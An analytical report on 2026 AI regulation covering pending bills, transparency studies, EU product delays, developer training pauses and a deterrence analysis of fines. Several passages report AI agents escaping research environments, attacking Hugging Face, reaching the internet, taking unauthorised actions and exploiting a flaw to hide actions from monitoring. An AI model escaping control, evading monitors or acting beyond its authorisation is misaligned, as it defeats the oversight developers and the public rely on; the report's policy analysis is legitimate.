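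The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both houses. Voter surveys suggest that worries about AI and data centres contributed to the Democrats' victory, according to a Financial Times report cited by Uuk. Democrats may prefer a federal law that adds to the states' rules, but Trump could veto it, and an override takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

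California can act without the federal government unless Congress stops it. The state's November recommendations have no legal force until lawmakers pass them, and legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, would decide whether to sign them. Becerra supported funding for CalCompute, the public computing service that the surcharge on audit fees would pay for, but promising that is much easier than promising to let officials shut down a model.

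Most California bills take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them, according to GovBuddy. Unless lawmakers pass an urgent measure, mandatory audits in California will therefore begin in 2028 at the earliest, the same year as in Illinois.

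## What developers have changed, and what breaking the rules would cost them

Until compulsory audits begin, most of the evidence on whether public rules have changed these companies comes from their documents, product launches and announcements. Documents are the weakest evidence because a company can write a new safety framework without changing how it trains, tests or secures its models.

### Changes on paper

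*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 points in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when xAI scored 14 and IBM scored 95. Part of the fall comes from changes to the index, which added new indicators that year, along with companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Even so, the results don't show that new laws had made the industry more open.

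Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored above the average, but the code is unlikely to be the reason. The researchers finalized the scores before October 2025, less than three months after the code came out, and companies that already disclosed a lot had less to lose by signing. Much of the documentation that the AI Act requires goes to the AI Office or to business customers, so a developer could comply fully and gain hardly any points for public disclosure.

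*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best practice in the 12 frameworks for each criterion would still have scored only 52 percent. Hardly any company stated in numbers how much risk it would accept, or how capable a model would have to be before the company paused development.

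Those grades date from just before SB 53 took effect, so they don't show a trend, but they would be a good baseline for measuring one. They also measure only the text of the frameworks, so a company that ignores its detailed framework would score higher than a careful company with a vague one.

Privacy policies have a longer history. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) traces the policies of 11 providers in five countries up to August 2025. Providers still used the vocabulary of the GDPR, even some with no legal obligation to do so, which fits Bradford's Brussels effect. Only Mistral, a French company, mentioned the AI Act, and only in a supplementary document. But the Act's duties for model providers began only in August 2025, and they don't require a company to mention the Act in its privacy policy.

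None of the three studies can isolate the effect of law. To do that, researchers would have to compare developers that a law covers with similar ones that it doesn't, before and after it takes effect. There are only about a dozen frontier developers, and the largest fall under almost every law. The same companies also faced hacking incidents, lawsuits and pressure from customers in 2026, so even a sharp rise in next year's scores could have several causes.

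### Access for official testers

Access to the models for testing has changed somewhat. In May 2026, LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that the EU was pressing Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos, while OpenAI was offering the Commission a new model that could find weaknesses in computer systems. By 14 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to most of the leading models and was testing them, according to Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, cited in Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*.

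OpenAI made its offer before 2 August, when the Commission could first compel access. OpenAI may have wanted to be on good terms with a regulator that was about to gain more power. LaCasse suggests that Anthropic's competitors were presenting themselves as alternatives to it, which would be a commercial motive. Regnier was also defending the Commission's record when he made his claim. It isn't publicly known whether any developer changed a model because of what the agency found.

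### Products that Europe gets late or not at all

When a company sells a product in America but not in Europe, European law is an obvious possible reason. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. Meta delayed or withheld about 26 percent of its releases in the EU and about 15 percent in the UK.

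That made 68 cases across the two markets. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation, usually data-protection law and its limits on training with personal data. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for European languages. The researchers relied on public sources, often the company's own explanation, and the study has not been formally peer reviewed.

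The comparison with Britain strengthens their case. Britain kept broadly the same data-protection law when it left the EU, yet had fewer delays. GovAI thinks this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If so, companies were responding to what they expected officials to do as well as to the text of the law.

The delays mostly affected particular ways of offering a model. Anthropic's web app offered Claude 3 Opus to European users 71 days late, but European programmers could build on the model as soon as Americans could. Delays became rarer, and in the first five months of 2026 the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or the UK. Companies had probably learned how to comply, and regulators had clarified what compliance meant.

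Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, quotes study co-author John Lidiard, who wants policymakers to count rollout delays as a drawback when they design AI rules. That is reasonable, but the study found no strong evidence that the AI Act itself had delayed anything. The Act's model duties had applied for only the last ten months of the study period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

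**Siri AI.** The clearest recent case involves a competition law, the Digital Markets Act. In June 2026 Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) announced that the company would not offer its new assistant on iPhones and iPads in the EU because of the Act, which requires Apple to give rival assistants the same access to those devices that Siri has. Apple said this would endanger users' privacy and proposed an intermediate layer of software, the "Trusted System Agent", to control what rivals could reach, but the Commission did not accept the proposal.

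Regnier replied that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", as MacRumors' *EU Says Decision Not to Launch Siri AI in Europe Is Apple's* (2026) reported. He said Apple had failed to find a solution that met EU standards and had simply asked for an exemption. The two accounts are compatible, because the law allowed Siri AI only on a condition that Apple would not meet.

Apple offers Siri AI to Europeans on the Mac but not on the iPhone or iPad. Heute's *Apple-KI* explains that the obligation to open up covers the iPhone and iPad because the EU classes them as dominant products. The Digital Markets Act is by far the best explanation for the difference. Siri AI still works fully only in American English, but that limit applies to the Mac too, so it doesn't explain why the other devices are excluded.

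Apple may also be delaying the product for longer than it needs to. SMARTmania's *Na Siri AI si uživatelé v Evropě počkají nekonečně dlouho* cites the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman, who says Apple is using the delay to put pressure on the Commission and hopes frustrated customers will turn against the EU's approach. He thought the end of March 2027 was the earliest realistic launch date. The law has changed what Apple does, but legislators wanted rival assistants on the iPhone, and so far Europeans have neither those assistants with full access nor the new Siri.

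**Dots and Muse.** OpenAI's assistant, dots, and Meta's Muse launched in the United States but largely not in the EU, and the reason is much harder to establish. Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026) blames the EU's strict technology laws, citing Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against monopolies. But those laws cover data protection, competition and AI, and any of them could be responsible.

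European law is a plausible cause of the delay in bringing OpenAI's dots to Europe, but a firmer conclusion would need a detailed explanation from OpenAI or a comparison like Apple's Mac. On 31 August the EU made ChatGPT the first chatbot on its list of digital services that face tougher safety rules, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). OpenAI launched dots without Europe about four weeks later, but companies on that list normally have four months before the extra duties apply. British subscribers also had to wait until December, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI rolls out AI assistant dots in UK* (2026), although the UK has neither the AI Act nor the Digital Markets Act. OpenAI may simply have chosen to launch at home first.

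In June 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta to keep WhatsApp open to rival chatbots, free of charge, while officials finish an investigation (Digital Journal's *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026)). The order clearly left Meta no choice, but it only covers who can reach WhatsApp's users and doesn't affect how Meta trains or tests its own models.

### The pauses of August and September

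Developers themselves made the largest known changes to training in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after the July escape. According to OpenAI's own *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on models meant for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

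OpenAI paused again in September and then held back a model. The table lists these decisions alongside the June export order, which Anthropic could not lift.

| Decision | What prompted it, by the available accounts | Other pressure at the time | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic takes Fable and Mythos offline, 12 June | The export order | Amazon's report of a jailbreak | The Commerce Department |
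| OpenAI pauses some training, announced 18 August | The attack on Hugging Face in July | EU enforcement powers since 2 August | OpenAI |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training, announced 31 August | Its models' break-ins, disclosed on 30 July | EU requests for information, sent a week earlier | Anthropic |
| OpenAI pauses training and internal use of its most capable models, 20 September | A research model reached the internet | EU requests; California's investigation | OpenAI |
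| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | The same, and a White House meeting the next day | OpenAI |

Incidents explain the timing of the pauses better than law does. The EU's duties on model safety had applied for a year without causing a known pause, and OpenAI's September pause began as soon as its model got out. No authority is known to have demanded any of the pauses. When journalists asked Regnier on 14 September about slowing AI development, he said the EU supported innovation and wanted the newest models in Europe, provided companies could prove they were safe.

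The law may still have influenced developers indirectly. A company that knows its agents can escape and carries on as before will look careless in any later lawsuit. OpenAI was also already facing questions from the Commission and an investigation by California's attorney general. These legal pressures and the incidents themselves were reasons to make the same changes, and the public evidence does not show how much each mattered.

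Anthropic paused some training six months after giving up its pledge to pause, although no rule or promise required it to. So the pledge was not necessary for a short, partial pause, but a longer one that let competitors catch up would be a much harder test of whether the company would pause without a pledge.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. It did not need anyone's permission to resume. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it had fixed these weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and its methods for shutting agents down.

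If OpenAI's account is accurate, it has made real changes to security during training, the stage that public rules reach least. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published a separate review on 22 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had found several weaknesses inside OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

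### A model kept from the public

GPT-6.1 Astra is the only one of these cases in which a developer gave up a planned release. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Associated Press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

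The announcement came a day before the chief executives met President Trump, which was convenient for a company that wanted to look responsible. But *The Wall Street Journal* broke the story, so OpenAI did not fully control the timing. Holding back a finished model is also more than a gesture, because the company gives up income by doing so.

No American statute barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. California's SB 53 could have mattered indirectly, because it requires developers to follow their own frameworks and OpenAI may have judged that the model fell short of its own, though it did not give that reason. The AI Act may still apply to the model if OpenAI keeps it in-house, as Andrš argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026). If OpenAI's staff use the model, some of the danger remains inside the company.

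Developers would find it easier to slow down if their rivals did too, but an agreement between them to do so may break antitrust law. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, notes that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver and outside evaluators. She adds that much of what he wanted had been law in Europe since August 2025, which he did not mention.

If California won its lawsuit, OpenAI would have to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI could not quietly drop these measures later.

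### The maximum penalties

The next table applies the largest fines to a developer with revenue of $40 billion a year, which is about $110 million a day or $76,000 a minute.

| Law | Maximum fine | Amount for this developer | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, model duties | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if higher | $1.2 billion | 11 days |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 13 minutes |
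| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million or $3 million | 13 or 39 minutes |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation for each defendant | $200,000 each for 80 incidents | Under 3 minutes |

The last row counts each of OpenAI's 80 reported losses of control once. Even if a court counted every hostile action against Hugging Face instead, the maximum penalty for each defendant would be less than ten hours' revenue.

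European laws that are not specifically about AI models have larger maximum fines. The maximum is 4 percent of turnover under the GDPR, 6 percent under the Digital Services Act and 10 percent under the Digital Markets Act, or 20 percent for a repeated breach. At 10 percent, the developer in the table would need more than five weeks to earn the fine. The larger fines may be one reason Apple keeps a product out of Europe because of the Digital Markets Act, while nobody has shown that the AI Act has had the same effect.

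### Would a fine deter an early release?

Suppose the developer skips the last four weeks of required tests and releases its new model early. The model earns a quarter of the company's revenue. Four weeks are 4/52 of a year, so the gain is

g = 1/4 × 4/52 ≈ 1.9% of annual revenue

or about $770 million. The largest fine under the AI Act is f = 3 percent. By Becker's deterrence condition, p × f must exceed g, so the fine deters the company only if

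p > 1.92 / 3 ≈ 64%

The Commission would have to discover and prove nearly two out of three such breaches and impose the maximum fine each time. If it punished one in twenty, the fine would have to exceed 38 percent of annual revenue.

SB 53's penalty alone would not deter this release, even if punishment were certain, unless a court found hundreds of violations. The gain from the release is about 770 times the maximum penalty for one violation.

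The example counts all the new model's revenue as gain, although some customers would otherwise have paid for the older model and running the new one costs money. It leaves out any lasting advantage from reaching the market first, which would make the gain larger. It also assumes that the company cares only about the average outcome, always receives the maximum fine and pays it at once. The next table changes the assumptions one at a time.

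| What changes | Gain, % of revenue | Loss if punished, % of revenue | Probability needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.9 | 3.0 | 64% |
| Only half of the model's revenue is extra profit | 1.0 | 3.0 | 32% |
| The company pays the fine three years later, and values money at 10 percent a year | 1.9 | 2.3 | 85% |
| The fine is 40 percent of the maximum | 1.9 | 1.2 | Impossible |
| Revenue has doubled since the year used for the fine | 1.9 | 1.5 | Impossible |
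| The company must also give up the gain | 1.9 | 4.9 | 39% |
| The EU also removes the model for six months, and Europe provides a fifth of its revenue | 1.9 | 5.5 | 35% |
| A court halts sales everywhere for eight weeks, with no fine | 1.9 | 3.8 | 50% |

The two impossible cases are realistic. Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI about 40 percent of the legal maximum, and a court later annulled the decision. The AI Act bases its maximum fine on revenue from the previous financial year, and leading developers have been growing very fast. If a company's revenue has risen by more than about 56 percent since then, the maximum fine is smaller than the gain in this example, even if the company is certain to be fined.

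California also wants OpenAI to give up profits, but this remedy works well only alongside a large fine. Without one, a company that is caught ends up no worse off than if it had obeyed, and it keeps all the profits if it escapes detection. With 80 penalties of $2,500 each, California would have to win almost every case to deter the release in the example.

Orders that stop sales have more force because they can last. A four-week worldwide halt cancels the gain from releasing four weeks early, and each further week costs the company more. A withdrawal from Europe alone is weaker. If Europe provides a fifth of the model's revenue, the withdrawal would have to last 20 weeks to cancel the same gain. The company would lose more if European business customers switched to a rival permanently.

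Damages depend on the harm a model does rather than on the company's size. A judgment of $1 billion would cost the developer in the example 2.5 percent of its revenue, not much less than the largest AI Act fine. But the company pays only if someone suffers a loss and can trace it to the skipped tests. If nothing goes wrong, or the victim cannot see the developer's records, the expected cost may be close to zero.

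A damaged reputation can hurt a company even if no official acts. If the early release drove away customers worth 2 percent of revenue for a year, the gain from releasing early would disappear. But those customers would have to find out, and an accident is far more visible than a missing test. Reputation therefore gives a developer a strong reason to prevent a public disaster, but much less reason to run tests, unless disclosure rules or whistleblowers would reveal that it had skipped them.

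OpenAI's September pause gives a rough idea of what a developer will give up for such reasons. If the 11-day pause delayed its next model by the same amount, and that model would have earned a quarter of $40 billion in annual revenue, the pause cost about $300 million in sales. That is 300 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, so fear of that fine was probably not why OpenAI paused.
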